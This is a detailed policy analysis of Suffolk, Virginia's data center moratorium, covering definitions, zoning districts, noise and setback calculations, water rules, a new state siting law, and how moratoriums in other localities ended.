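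Suffolk appears to have given up little by pausing, since no company was known to have applied. A short pause is also unlikely to make the city miss the boom. The industry's difficulties are mostly in Northern Virginia, where QTS abandoned its legal fight for the Digital Gateway in July. In Bloomberg Government's *Virginia’s AI Data Center Gravy Train Shows Signs of Slowing* (2026), one lawyer expected work in the state to level off within 18 months, but another, who represents Amazon, said there was plenty of room further south.

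Preparation can also attract companies. According to JLARC, Mecklenburg County won a Microsoft data center mainly because it had a suitable site ready when the company was looking. If Suffolk uses the pause to choose sites with enough power and water and few neighbors, it may end up more attractive to companies than it was in May. The industry's argument gets stronger with each month that the city does nothing.

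### The case for waiting

Opponents can point to Great Oak as evidence that a city can't easily make a data center quieter once it is running. The groundwater report gives them another argument, specific to eastern Virginia. It came out a month after Suffolk's council asked for the ban, so a city that approved a data center with evaporative cooling in the spring would not have known the state's findings.

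Most data centers cause no noise complaints, and companies can choose cooling systems that use little water, so the industry can argue that these problems call for good conditions on individual projects, not a ban. But with Stratford Solar, the council didn't know which conditions to ask for. JLARC found that local staff could generally handle data center applications except on noise, and even planners in a county with data center experience weren't sure their new noise rules would work.

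The evidence for a pause is strongest on noise and water, where the harm is local and depends on choices a company makes before construction. It is weakest on electricity, because Suffolk's residents will pay for the region's growth wherever the data centers are built. The first public water reports and Dominion's next rate review, both due in 2027, will provide some of the missing information.

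## Writing the permanent rules

Kevin Wyne, Suffolk's planning director, told the council in May that the permanent rules would probably set standards for noise, setbacks and buffers (strips of planting or open land between neighboring uses), WHRO reported. The city would also consider requiring developers to analyze their projects' utility needs. His staff were studying the experience of places with more data centers. Several Virginia localities have written definitions and numerical standards that Suffolk could copy, but most of their rules leave gaps that a developer could exploit.

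### Defining a data center

Suffolk's planners were already working on a definition of data centers in May. In James City County, near Williamsburg, zoning administrator Christy Parrish told a county committee in June 2025 that the ordinance didn't define data centers and that the county treated them as warehouses (WYDaily, 2025). Developers could therefore build them in several districts with no special review. Suffolk's planners later warned about the same reading of the warehouse provisions.

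James City County fixed the problem in September 2025. Its *Ordinance No. 31A-364* (2025) defines a data center as a facility for storing, managing, processing and transmitting digital data, including supporting equipment such as backup generators, cooling systems and substations. The definition excludes cryptocurrency mines and server rooms that are accessory to a site's main use. York County's *Proposed Ordinance No. 25-16* (2025) has a shorter definition with neither exclusion. Read literally, it could cover an insurance office that keeps its own servers.

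James City's text is the better model for Suffolk. Generators and chillers cause most of the noise, and a company can't easily argue that they are a separate use if the definition names them. But both exclusions need tightening. The owner of a million-square-foot warehouse could fill a tenth of it, or 100,000 square feet, with servers and call them accessory. Suffolk could cap accessory server space in square feet instead of as a share of the building, and specify that servers rented to other companies are never accessory.

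Like a data center, a cryptocurrency mine is a building full of computers that need power and cooling. If Suffolk left mines out of its definition of a data center and wrote no other rule for them, a mine would be an unlisted use, and its owner could still try the warehouse argument that the definition was meant to prevent.

Developers could also convert Suffolk's existing warehouses into data centers. A moratorium text from Savannah, Georgia, bars owners from converting warehouses and large industrial buildings of 200,000 square feet or more. Suffolk may not need a separate clause on conversions if its rules make clear that filling an existing building with servers requires the same approval as a new data center.

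The city should also avoid using two terms for nearly the same thing. Albemarle County's *Read the Draft Ordinance* (2025) describes separate definitions for a data center and a "data processing facility". Where two terms overlap, an applicant will choose the one with easier rules.

### Size classes

Suffolk's planners have considered treating data centers differently according to their resource needs. It may not be lawful to sort them by megawatts, which would be the obvious way to do this. According to Albemarle County's *Data Center Regulations*, a Virginia county may set a maximum size and height for data centers but has no authority to regulate them by energy consumption, technology, employment or customers served. This is one county's view of its powers, and no court is known to have tested it. But Suffolk gets its zoning powers from the same state legislature, so ignoring that view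 would be risky.

Floor area is legally safer, but it's a poor guide to electricity use. Doug Fuller's rejected project in Chesapeake would have drawn up to 200 megawatts in 350,000 square feet. At that density, a 250,000-square-foot building would draw about 143 megawatts, and Suffolk would have to cap buildings at 175,000 square feet to keep each one to 100 megawatts. That cap would also restrict a storage center that drew far less power. A company could get around a per-building cap by putting up three buildings just under the limit, so the city would need to count all the floor area in a project, including later phases.

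Fairfax County uses size to decide who approves a project. Under rules its board adopted in September 2024, companies can build data centers up to a certain size by right in several districts, and larger ones need a special exception, the county's version of a conditional use permit. Two industrial districts, I-5 and I-6, are exempt from that requirement. In November 2026, Norfolk was considering requiring council approval for large data centers, according to WHRO. A rule like this saves the council from voting on harmless projects, but companies will tend to design buildings just under the size limit.

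Virginia Beach instead sorted data centers by function. Its council wants to ban traditional and hyperscale centers. In a June presentation, Peter Wallace, the city's information technology director, described the other two categories, subsea cable landing sites and colocation facilities, as low-impact, according to WHRO's *Massive data centers aren’t welcome in Virginia Beach, council signals* (2026). The city already has two colocation facilities, Telxius and Globalinx, and its development authority had given Globalinx an $800,000 grant the month before. Councilmember Worth Remick called the cable landing sites "a precious thing" and wanted the new rules to be specific about what they allowed.

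Colocation is the hardest type of data center to define because the word describes a business arrangement, not a size. A colocation building can be as big as a hyperscale center, and one cloud company could rent nearly all of it. A rule based on the number of tenants would also come close to regulating data centers by the customers they serve, which Albemarle thinks a county can't do. Virginia Beach will probably need a size limit for colocation in any case.

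Suffolk has less reason to copy these categories. It has no ocean coast where transatlantic cables could land. Virginia Beach officials also argued that their city lacked the land for large centers, which isn't true of Suffolk. Two classes based on total floor area would be simpler, with noise and water standards that apply to both.

### Choosing districts

Wyne said in May that staff were narrowing their search to parts of zoning districts to keep data centers away from homes, schools and parks. He told the council that once staff had picked the right districts, they would have to look at where those districts were.

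Chesapeake found more than 27,000 residential parcels within 500 feet of land where a company could build a data center by right, Virginia Business reported. Suffolk's planners could make the same count for the M-1 and M-2 industrial districts before deciding whether all of either district is suitable for data centers.

James City County limits data centers to one district, its general industrial M-2, and requires a special use permit there. John McGlennon, vice chair of its board, said there were "not really very many good places" for data centers in the county, according to WHRO's *James City County is the latest Virginia county to regulate data centers* (2025). A one-district rule is easy to understand, but it treats an M-2 parcel beside a subdivision the same as one beside a rail yard.

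An overlay district, which adds rules to part of a locality's existing zoning map, can be more precise. Prince William County created one for data centers in 2016, on office and industrial land near transmission lines of at least 115 kilovolts. Building near existing lines reduces the need for new ones. But a map drawn around power lines doesn't necessarily keep data centers away from homes, and companies inside the overlay could build by right. Wyne's remarks suggest that Suffolk would consider distance from homes first. It could draw an overlay that included only industrial land far enough from houses, schools and parks, then check which parts had power nearby.

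Chesapeake's planners had proposed allowing data centers in industrial districts and in an overlay around Fentress Airfield. Nearly 40 people spoke against the recommendations in August, and the council removed the Fentress area, WVTF reported. Land near an airfield may seem suitable because aircraft noise discourages housing, but the people who live there may disagree. Suffolk could expect similar objections if it chose sites in its farming areas.

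Listing the districts that allow data centers doesn't fully settle where they are prohibited. The draft in Prince William County's *Zoning Text Amendment to the Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District* (2026) also lists districts that prohibit them, including agricultural and residential ones. A similar list in Suffolk would rule out the warehouse argument in those districts.

Rezoning leaves another gap. Suppose Suffolk allowed data centers by right in M-2, and a company persuaded the council to rezone a farm to M-2 for a warehouse. Unless the company had promised to build only a warehouse, it could build a data center instead without another vote. Requiring a permit for each data center would prevent this.

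### By right or by permit

Wyne's reported remarks left open whether the council would vote on each project, as Chesapeake's council now will. Chesapeake Councilmember Amanda Newins, who wrote the version of the measure that passed 9-0 in August, said that a project with such heavy demands shouldn't go ahead "without the community having a voice". The Chesapeake council ended by-right data centers but postponed decisions on setbacks and noise limits. Until it makes those decisions, it can refuse a project but has few published standards for judging one.

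Fairfax does almost the reverse. Many data centers there don't need a vote, but all must meet fixed standards for setbacks, screening and building design, and their owners must submit noise studies. A company knows in advance what it has to do, and a council member can't waive a setback as a favor. The weakness is that staff must approve a project that meets the standards, even if the standards turn out to be too loose. Councilmember John Rector expects Suffolk's first attempt to need changes, so approving data centers without a vote would be risky at the start.

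Permits also have a weakness, because a council can approve a bad project, as Suffolk's did with Stratford Solar. James City County's *Data Facilities Policy* (2025) is meant to guide its board's decisions. It provides that data centers "should not be located within 1,000 feet of occupied dwellings" and that the board may attach conditions to individual permits to keep them consistent with the policy. But the word "should" leaves the board free to approve a data center 600 feet from a home.

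The county has since considered giving the policy more force. A proposal due for a board hearing on 17 November would require every data center applicant to submit information following the policy, and the county couldn't waive the requirement, according to the Williamsburg Independent's *James City may soon require data center impact studies* (2026). The proposal wouldn't necessarily make the 1,000 feet a binding minimum.

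Chesapeake planned to set baseline requirements in its zoning ordinance and add a policy to its comprehensive plan, the city's long-range guide to development, to help staff judge individual sites, according to WTKR's *Chesapeake City Council begins process to create data center guidelines* (2026). This seems the best arrangement for Suffolk too, as long as the important numbers go in the ordinance. The council could then use permits to require more than the minimum, but not less.

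Prince William's change would end by-right approval after companies have already arrived. The draft its board put forward in June would let a company keep building by right in the overlay if, by the day of adoption, it has one of several kinds of approval and has spent heavily in reliance on it. These conditions closely follow the state's test for vested rights. But the draft would also protect a company that has no approval if it files an application within 90 days after adoption and spends substantially on pursuing it.

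The 90-day grace period helps companies that have spent money on designs, and it may keep the county out of court. It also gives everyone else three months to file under the old rules. Suffolk has no known applicants to protect, so it can leave out a grace period, which is probably the biggest practical advantage of having acted early.

### What the new state law requires

Wyne told the council that cities would be able to require utility needs analyses once new legislation took effect in July. However, the Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026), section 15.2-2209.5, applies only to a "high energy use facility", meaning one that the applicant reasonably expects, when filing, to need 100 megawatts or more from its electric utility.

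Before a locality approves a rezoning, special exception or special use permit for a new facility of this kind, it must obtain two things:

- a study by the applicant of the facility's sound at homes and schools within 500 feet of the property boundary
- a form from the electric utility that describes the substations that would serve the facility and the transmission voltage it would need

The locality may also require the applicant to study effects on ground and surface water, agricultural resources, parks, registered historic sites and forestland. Unless Suffolk's own ordinance makes these studies mandatory, a future council could choose not to require them.

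Suppose a company wants to build a 120-megawatt data center in Suffolk and the new rules require a conditional use permit, the city's name for a special use permit. Before the council could approve the project, the company would have to submit the sound study and the utility would have to submit its form. The council could also ask for a water study. All of this would have to happen within the 12 months the state usually allows for a decision.

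A 90-megawatt center on the same site would need neither document under state law, although it might sound no different to a neighbor than the larger one. The section expressly leaves existing local zoning powers unchanged, so Suffolk could still ask for a sound study. Asking every data center for one would also avoid the argument over whether localities can regulate by energy consumption.

| Proposal | Does state law require the sound study and utility form? |
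|---|---|
| 120 megawatts, with a conditional use permit | Yes, before the council approves it |
| 90 megawatts, with a conditional use permit | No |
| 120 megawatts, by right | No |
| 120 megawatts, including 40 from turbines on the site | No, because the utility would supply only 80 |
| 90 megawatts at first, with another 90 later | Probably not at either stage |

The duty doesn't apply to by-right projects because it arises only when a locality approves a rezoning, special exception or special use permit, and they need none of these. Staff approve their site plans, which the section doesn't mention. A city that allowed the largest data centers by right would therefore give up the state's protections for the projects the General Assembly had in mind.

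The definition counts only power from the utility, so a new center that ran entirely on its own gas turbines, as the Vantage center in Loudoun County does, could fall outside the section no matter how much power it used.

The law exempts expansions of less than 100 megawatts at a site that already has approval, so a company could probably reach 180 megawatts in two steps. But it couldn't pretend to have no plans for a second phase, because the test is what the applicant reasonably anticipates when it files. A contract with the utility for 180 megawatts would be good evidence that the company anticipated needing that much, and Suffolk could ask to see such contracts.

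State law doesn't set a noise limit or a setback. The locality must use the studies to check whether a project fits its comprehensive plan and complies with its noise and zoning rules, "if any". A sound study that predicts 58 decibels at a bedroom window is of little use unless the city has set a noise limit.

### Noise limits

Suffolk could start from its noise limit for solar farms, which must stay below 45 decibels at nearby residential property lines. Other localities have proposed looser limits for data centers. Chesapeake's planning commission recommended 60 decibels by day and 55 at night, according to WHRO's *Chesapeake Planning Commission recommends approving data center policy* (2026). James City's policy sets 55 decibels or the existing background level, whichever is higher.

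The decibel scale is logarithmic, so these differences are bigger than they look. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, and people hear it as roughly twice as loud. Suffolk would have trouble explaining why it allows a data center that runs all night to be twice as loud as a solar farm that goes quiet after dark. But 45 decibels may be below the background noise next to a highway, where inspectors would struggle to tell how much of the sound came from the data center.

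James City's rule deals with the highway problem but could let noise rise with each new data center. If the background level is 60 decibels, a data center may add 60 of its own, and the total rises to 63. A second data center could then treat 63 as the existing level. Suffolk could prevent this by measuring the background once, before any data center opens, and using that figure for later projects too.

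Most noise limits use the A-weighted scale, which would also discount much of a data center's low hum. The C-weighted scale counts low frequencies almost fully. A hum of 70 decibels at 63 hertz, about two octaves below middle C, would measure about 44 on the A scale and 69 on the C scale. That hum would meet even Suffolk's solar limit if the city measured on the A scale and applied no penalty for tonal noise.

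In April 2026, York County's planning commission backed a remedy, a cap of 65 C-weighted decibels, according to Citizen Portal's *Planning commission advances updated data‑center rules*, a machine-written meeting summary. The 63-hertz hum would exceed that cap. Suffolk could adopt both kinds of limit, along with the tonal penalty it already uses for solar farms, but it should have an acoustics engineer choose the numbers.

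### Setbacks

Wyne expects the rules to include setbacks, which range from 200 feet to half a mile in other places. A simple formula helps compare their effect on noise. In open air, sound from a small source falls by 20 × log10(d2/d1) decibels between a distance d1 and a greater distance d2.

A cooling unit that produces 60 decibels at 100 feet would produce about 46 at 500 feet. The distance is five times as great, the logarithm of 5 is about 0.7, and 20 times that is 14, so the level drops by about 14 decibels. The table applies the same formula to the setbacks that other localities have adopted or proposed. The last column assumes ten identical units close together, which are 10 decibels louder than one.

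| Setback | Where it comes from | One unit | Ten units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 feet | Fairfax, from a data center building to a residential lot line | 54 | 64 |
| 300 feet | Fairfax, from generators and other equipment to a lot line | 50 | 60 |
| 500 feet | Chesapeake's draft, before the planning commission changed it | 46 | 56 |
| 1,000 feet | James City's policy, to an occupied home | 40 | 50 |
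| 2,640 feet (half a mile) | Chesapeake planning commission, to an existing home | 32 | 42 |

One unit would meet a 55-decibel limit at every distance in the table. Ten units would slightly exceed it at 500 feet and would have to stand about 560 feet away. To meet Suffolk's 45-decibel solar limit, they would have to be nearly 1,800 feet away. A hundred units would add 20 decibels to the level of one unit, compared with 10 for ten units, so the level would still be 60 decibels at 1,000 feet.

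Sound from a large data center also fades more slowly with distance than sound from a small source. Someone standing near a long row of chillers is close to some units and far from others, so walking away from the row doesn't increase all the distances equally. Near the row, the sound falls by only about three decibels for each doubling of distance, compared with six for a small source. A row that measured 60 decibels at 100 feet could still measure 53 at 500.

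The formula accounts only for sound spreading out. Over long distances, air also absorbs sound, high frequencies much more than low ones. Walls and windows block high frequencies better too. In a bedroom 1,000 feet away, the hiss of the fans may have faded while most of the hum remains. Fans running at slightly different speeds can also make the hum rise and fall, which is harder to ignore than a steady sound.

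A long row of equipment can therefore be louder at a distance than the simple formula predicts, and its hum can bother people more than the decibel level suggests. Barriers, quieter equipment, the data center building itself and absorption by the air all reduce the noise. The formula is useful for rejecting a setback that is plainly too short, but it can't replace a noise study of an actual design.

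Localities also measure setbacks from different places. Fairfax measures from the residential lot line, as Chesapeake's original draft did, which protects gardens and any homes built later. Chesapeake's planning commission chose to measure from existing homes instead, and James City's policy measures from occupied ones. If a house stands 400 feet inside its lot, a data center that meets James City's distance could be 600 feet from the lot line, and a new house on the rest of the lot could be much closer to the noise. The lot line is the better starting point for Suffolk because its rural lots are large.

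A half-mile setback rules out about 500 acres around a single house, compared with 72 acres for a 1,000-foot setback and 18 for a 500-foot one. If Suffolk adopted half a mile, a few scattered farmhouses could exclude data centers from most of an industrial district. Residents might want that, but if no site in the city qualified, the setback would amount to a permanent ban, and a developer could challenge it as one.

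Even a moderate setback can determine whether a small site is usable. Fuller's Chesapeake site was 22.6 acres. If it were square, each side would be about 992 feet long. With residential lots on all four sides, Fairfax's 200-foot setback would leave about 350,000 square feet to build on, enough for his whole building on one floor but nothing else. A 500-foot setback would leave no room.

Fairfax allows shorter distances by special exception and lets equipment stand closer than 300 feet if the building separates it from homes. Allowing equipment closer behind a building makes sense because a large building blocks sound. The special exception is riskier because companies will ask for it wherever land is tight. Before the council considers such a request, Suffolk could require a sound study showing that homes would get no more noise at the shorter distance.

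Buffers reduce noise less than many people expect. Chesapeake's draft would require agricultural buffers and limit buildings to 95 feet. Prince William's draft would require plantings on an earth bank at least six feet high. Trees hide a building but block little sound unless the belt is very deep. An earth bank can reduce noise from equipment on the ground, but not much from chillers on the roof of a 95-foot building.

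### Water rules

The standards Wyne reportedly listed in May didn't include water, although an analysis of utility needs would presumably cover it. Since then, the state has warned that eastern Virginia's aquifers have little room for large new withdrawals. Chesapeake has gone further than most places by barring data centers from using groundwater.

That clause was a response to worries about a particular site. Praetorian Fund, an investor whose portfolio includes a data center company, had just bought the 4,000-acre Frank Williams Farm Tract in southeastern Chesapeake, WVTF reported. Praetorian hadn't announced what it would build. The tract has no connection to public utilities, so a data center there would need its own wells, which the ban on groundwater rules out, or a new water main.

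Copying this clause would only partly protect Suffolk's aquifer, because the city's utility gets some of its water from wells. A data center that couldn't drill could still buy city water, and the utility might have to pump more to supply it. A limit on total water use would be more effective, especially on the hottest days, when evaporative cooling needs the most water and residents are watering their lawns.

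Suffolk could also require closed-loop cooling or treated wastewater. In Albemarle's view, a county can't regulate data centers by the technology they use, so a cap on water use may be safer than a rule that names a cooling system. Chesapeake's draft policy recommended "water conservation methods" without setting a number, so a company could easily claim to follow it while saving little water.

### Studies before and after construction

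The utility analysis that Wyne wants would have to cover more than the state's form. The form identifies substations and the transmission voltage, but it doesn't have to show how much electricity a project would use in each phase or anything about water. York's proposal would require detailed letters from electric and water utilities, including the sources of energy and the projected use for each phase. It would also add rules for hazardous materials and change the rules for testing generators.

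The permanent rules should also address substations, because they can stand closer to homes than the data centers they serve. Fairfax County's *Board of Supervisors Approves Electrical Substation Zoning Amendment* (2025) describes larger setbacks, stronger screening and required noise studies near homes, though companies can still build substations by right in industrial areas. Suffolk already requires a conditional use permit for most transformer stations. It would make sense for the council to consider the substation and the data center together, so that it doesn't approve a building and then feel obliged to approve the power lines.

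Chesapeake's draft policy would make applicants hold at least two neighborhood meetings before a public hearing and limit their use of non-disclosure agreements. These rules would help residents learn about projects while they can still be changed. However, meetings cannot replace measurements, and few residents may attend, as happened with Stratford Solar.

Fairfax requires noise studies before and after construction. Suffolk should probably do the same, since Stratford's developer promised it would be quiet and the city had no easy remedy when residents complained. A data center can take several years to reach its full electricity demand, and a half-empty building needs less cooling, so a test in the first month could miss most of the noise. The city could require another test at full load and bar the owner from opening more buildings on the site until the existing ones met the limit.

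## How a moratorium ends

Suffolk's ban is supposed to end when the city has permanent rules, but the ban is only six weeks old and nobody has said how long the rules will take. Pauses elsewhere have led to new rules, extensions, permanent bans and lawsuits.

### Four pauses and what followed

| Place | First pause | Deadline | What followed | Effect on projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluvanna County, Virginia | 136 days, from 17 September 2025 | 31 January 2026 | Special use permits replaced by-right approval | No named project affected |
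| Athens-Clarke County, Georgia | About three months, from December 2025 | Extended in March to 5 June 2026 | Rules adopted on 7 April, and more ordered the same day | None reported |
| Groton, Connecticut | One year, for data centers over 5,000 square feet | Not reported | A ban on data centers over 12,500 square feet | None reported |
| Charlotte, North Carolina | 150 days, from 8 June 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Extended to 18 October 2027 at the latest | Approved projects can continue; none reported to have left |

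Fluvanna County had much the same problem as Suffolk. Companies could build data centers by right in its I-1 and I-2 districts, so the board of supervisors halted new applications and told staff to write an amendment, according to Moratorium Nation's *Virginia Moratoria* (2026), part of an open dataset. The county finished the amendment in four and a half months, probably because it only required a special use permit in both districts and revised the definition of a data center. Suffolk's planners also want to write detailed standards, so they will probably need longer.

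By February 2026, Athens-Clarke County had draft rules that called for closed-loop cooling and, at data centers over 5 megawatts, on-site clean energy generation. Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that the mayor and commissioners extended the pause in March, after ten hours of meetings, and adopted the rules in April. They immediately asked the planning commission for more rules, including a size limit, plans for closing old data centers and a 500-foot setback from any property line.

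This approach could suit Suffolk, because if the second set of rules is late, the first still applies. The risk is that a company gets a project approved under the first set before the second takes effect.

Groton's permanent ban is narrower than its pause, which also covered data centers between 5,000 and 12,500 square feet. But a typical Virginia data center is 20 times the size of the larger figure, so the ban still keeps out nearly the whole commercial industry. The AI Now Institute's *Moratoriums*, a policy guide that favors such pauses, calls Groton a strong example but gives no dates.

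Charlotte planned to spend 75 days studying data centers and 75 days writing and adopting any new rules. In August the city still expected its council could act near the November deadline, according to the City of Charlotte's *City Outlines Data Center Engagement Opportunities for Community* (2026). By 14 September, about three weeks into the second period, staff were briefing the council on an extension. The council unanimously approved the extension on 26 October, ten days before the pause was due to end.

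*Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (WSOC-TV, 2026) reports that Charlotte City Council members said they needed more study time and were waiting for North Carolina's legislature, which was considering a two-year statewide moratorium. Some also relayed labor unions' complaints that union members were losing work because of the pause. Turner's *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months* (2026) reports that Councilmember Kimberly Owens said the council had no other option. She was right in that the city would otherwise have had to take applications under its old rules. But the moratorium, originally 150 days, could now last 497, and the city plans to use a consultant during the extension to help write the detailed requirements.

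None of these four cases shows whether a pause drives projects away for good. The AI Now Institute warns that local moratoriums can push projects into neighboring places with weaker rules. It cites a developer that moved a project from Memphis across the state line to Mississippi because of local opposition, but it doesn't mention a moratorium in Memphis.

Developers who have spent money may sue instead of leaving. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes a company that sued Chatham County, North Carolina, after spending over $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center. Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium two weeks after adopting it because a developer had sued for $100 million. The developer later dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees. Hill County was in a much weaker position than Suffolk because Texas counties generally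 have no zoning power. In addition, no developer is known to have money at stake in Suffolk.

### How many places have paused

The largest recent count comes from GatherGov, a company that monitors local government meetings and sells the results to developers and investors. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) reported on 10 September that 270 localities had adopted a moratorium and 25 more had extended one. The company searched meeting records from more than 9,000 cities and counties since January and used an AI model to sort the discussions into stages. Its headline figure of 632 places that "hit pause" is misleading because it includes places that had only introduced an ordinance or ordered a study. Suffolk was still at that earlier stage in September.

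Other counts are much lower. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported that the National League of Cities had found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or permanent ban, but noted that the list was far from complete. A Georgia Tech tracker had found almost 40 in Georgia alone. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, counted 54 local moratoriums nationwide in July, S&P Global reported. GatherGov's total is probably more accurate because the company searched many more records, although an AI model can misread a meeting.

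Moratorium Nation (2026), which used AI agents to collect about 4,400 documents, had counted 222 moratoriums by April, including those on solar farms, wind farms, battery storage and cryptocurrency mines. The only one it found in Virginia was Fluvanna's, which had already ended. Suffolk therefore acted late by national standards but was among the first places in Virginia to adopt a moratorium.

WilmerHale reports that localities often repeal a moratorium or let it lapse once they have permanent standards, as Social Circle, Georgia, did. GatherGov found 25 extensions but only five repeals and three expirations. These counts may understate how often moratoriums end, because most began in 2026 and the most common length is 12 months, so many haven't reached their first deadline. GatherGov may also miss moratoriums that lapse without appearing in meeting records.

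### A fixed date or finished rules

A fixed end date puts pressure on a city to finish, but it can also leave too little time. If Suffolk had copied Charlotte's 150 days, its ban would end on 20 March 2027. Suffolk took 126 days to get its simple ban from the council's first request to the final vote. At that pace, the planners would have had 24 days to draft the permanent rules before sending them to the planning commission, and they would have had to rush the draft or the hearings to meet the deadline.

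Missing the deadline could be worse than rushing, because once the ban expired, a developer could again argue that a data center is a kind of warehouse. The council would probably have extended the ban to prevent that, so a short deadline would have achieved little. Edenton, North Carolina, adopted a 60-day pause on 10 November, and its council members were already talking about extending it, according to Albemarle Observer's *Edenton approves data center moratorium as residents call for stronger safeguards* (2026). The AI Now Institute recommends moratoriums of at least 180 days to give residents time to take part.

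Suffolk avoids that gap because its ban lasts until the rules are finished. The council appears to have put the ban in the zoning ordinance itself, so a single amendment could replace it with the new standards.

If Suffolk's ordinance has no end date, nothing forces the city to finish its new rules. Charlotte's council had to hold a public hearing on extending its moratorium, and members had to explain why the rules weren't ready. Without that requirement, Suffolk's ban could continue for years because planners are busy with other work, even if no one decides that it should.

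It can also be unclear when the rules count as finished. Chesapeake's pause was to end early once the city had a data center policy. The city adopted new zoning rules in August, but the council kept the pause for further discussion, WTKR reported. Suffolk could avoid this confusion by listing what the permanent rules must contain for the ban to end.

Virginia Beach's 12-month pause could run out before the city has an ordinance. As of August, officials had given no timeline for writing one, according to WVTF. DeKalb County, Georgia, was stricter, extending its moratorium through March 2027 and requiring a review of a study before lifting it, Adhikari reported.

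Regular public progress reports would probably work better for Suffolk than an expiry date. If the planning director had to report to the council every three months, residents would find out about delays without the ban lapsing. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials use the time to collect data, inform the public and bring lawmakers, companies and residents together. Public reports would show whether Suffolk is doing that.

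### Permanent bans

Some places have decided they don't want data centers at all. Warrenton, a town in Fauquier County, Virginia, had allowed them in its industrial district with a special use permit since 2021. It already had many of the standards that Suffolk lacks, including a 100-foot setback, a normal minimum lot size of 25 acres and a ban on using drinking water for cooling.

In March 2025 Warrenton's town council began an amendment to prohibit data centers throughout the town, according to the town's *Staff Report*. The planning commission supported it 4-1 in May. Warrenton Town Council's *An Ordinance to Approve ZOTA-25-1 a Zoning Ordinance Text Amendment* (2025), dated 8 July, gives the council's reason, which was that data centers did not further public health, safety and welfare. Warrenton's experience suggests that writing good standards doesn't settle the political argument,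 because a later council can still ban data centers.

Buchanan, a town in western Virginia, made a similar change in June 2026, when its council voted unanimously to remove data processing as a by-right use in the manufacturing district (de Simone, 2026, *Buchanan Council repeals data processing use, adopts FY 2026-27 budget*).

Front Royal's council called for a moratorium on data center applications while the town prepares a ban. The planning commission had been working on performance standards, but on 23 June, at a meeting that drew more than 300 people, the council unanimously rejected an amendment that would have allowed data centers in one industrial district by special use permit. It gave staff and the commission 60 days to write a ban covering every district, according to Royal Examiner's *Town Council Begins Process for Data Center Prohibition*.

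The commission unanimously recommended the ban on 29 July, although several members thought the standards could have worked. Planning director Lauren Kopishke disagreed with the ban and advised the town to adopt the new definitions and control data centers through permits, according to Royal Examiner's *Definition and Prohibition of Data Centers Recommended Unanimously*. Her objection is sound for a town confident it can refuse bad projects, but residents who don't trust future councils have reason to prefer a ban.

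Writing the ban then took longer than the council expected. The commission's draft covered any computing facility that used at least 500 kilowatts, with exceptions for places like hospitals. The town's outside lawyers removed the threshold and the prohibition's wording, and suggested excluding data centers except existing lawful ones. Royal Examiner's *Town Council’s Data Center Dialogue Plays Out Against September 11 Backdrop* reported that the final vote could be delayed from 28 September to the end of October, so the town would have to extend its moratorium. No final vote is known.

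A pause can also lead to a ban when voters replace the council. Five of the nine seats on Chesapeake's council were on the ballot in November 2026, and all five winners had signed a petition opposing data centers, according to Holly (2026), in *All 5 Chesapeake council winners say they oppose data centers*. Chesapeake's pause must end by March, and the new majority might choose stricter rules than the old council intended. In Monterey Park, California, 88 percent of voters chose in June to turn a moratorium into a permanent ban, which only another public vote can undo.

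Adhikari found that places with an active project tend to seek permanent bans, while those that act before anyone applies tend to choose pauses and studies. Suffolk fits the second group, and its leaders have talked about writing rules, not a permanent ban. San Marcos, Texas, is one exception to the pattern. It voted 4-3 to ban data centers when none were proposed inside the city, though developers had proposed at least two just outside it.

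### What the state could change

The Virginia General Assembly could pause new data centers statewide before Suffolk finishes its work. Delegate Irene Shin proposed such a pause in January 2026. The General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1515* (2026) would have barred every locality from giving final approval to a new data center until utilities had met all pending requests from data centers for electrical connections or until 1 July 2028, whichever came first. Because companies keep making new requests, the pause would probably have lasted until the 2028 date.

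The bill covered site plans as well as rezonings and special use permits, so it would have applied to by-right projects too. It would also have given localities clear legal authority to withhold approval.

A House subcommittee voted on 2 February 2026 to carry the bill over to the 2027 session, according to Cardinal News' *New governor could see new versions of old bills seeking to regulate* (2026). Virginia laws normally take effect on 1 July, so if the bill passed in 2027 with its dates unchanged, the pause would last a year at most.

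Newer proposals would last longer. In October a state senator from Loudoun County filed a bill for a three-year moratorium (Thompson, *State Senator Files Legislation for Three-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers*, 2026). It is one of several moratorium bills for the session that starts in January (Virginia Mercury, *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session*, 2026). Roanoke's council has asked for a two-year moratorium, though its request has no legal effect. "A pause would be prudent because there has been such rapid expansion," Vice Mayor Terry McGuire said (Verrelli).

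A statewide pause is far from certain. Virginia lawmakers introduced more than 60 bills about data centers in 2026 and postponed or abandoned about half of them, according to Seltzer's *Data center regulation was a hot topic in General Assembly*. Governors in other states have also been cautious. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium in April because it didn't exempt a project at a former mill, the Rockefeller Institute reported. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause for data centers over 20 megawatts, but Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued a narrower order that pauses environmental permits for those over 50 megawatts. Virginia Governor Abigail Spanberger has her own plan, which some lawmakers consider too weak.

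Suffolk will need its own rules even if a state moratorium passes. A pause on approvals wouldn't set a noise limit or choose which industrial land is suitable, and companies could apply again when it ended. The greater risk is that Suffolk will treat the debate in Richmond as a reason to stop work on its rules, as Charlotte partly did with North Carolina's debate. The city could instead finish its rules and amend them later if the state changes the city's powers.

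### How to tell whether Suffolk is making progress

Suffolk is not known to have published a draft of its permanent rules as of early December 2026. That isn't alarming after six weeks, but it makes a quick finish unlikely. If the permanent rules took 126 days to adopt, as the ban did, the council would have to send a draft to the planning commission by 16 December to adopt it within six months of the ban.

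A year is more realistic and is the most common length elsewhere. The dates below assume the same 126-day process. Outsiders can use them as benchmarks, but the city hasn't committed to any of them.

| Date | Sign that the pause is working | Sign that it is stalling |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2027, when Chesapeake's pause must end | Planners have published a draft with a definition, a list of districts and noise limits | The planning commission has had no data center item on its agendas since the ban |
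| 17 June 2027 | The council has sent a draft to the planning commission | The council is waiting for the state, or the planners can't give a date |
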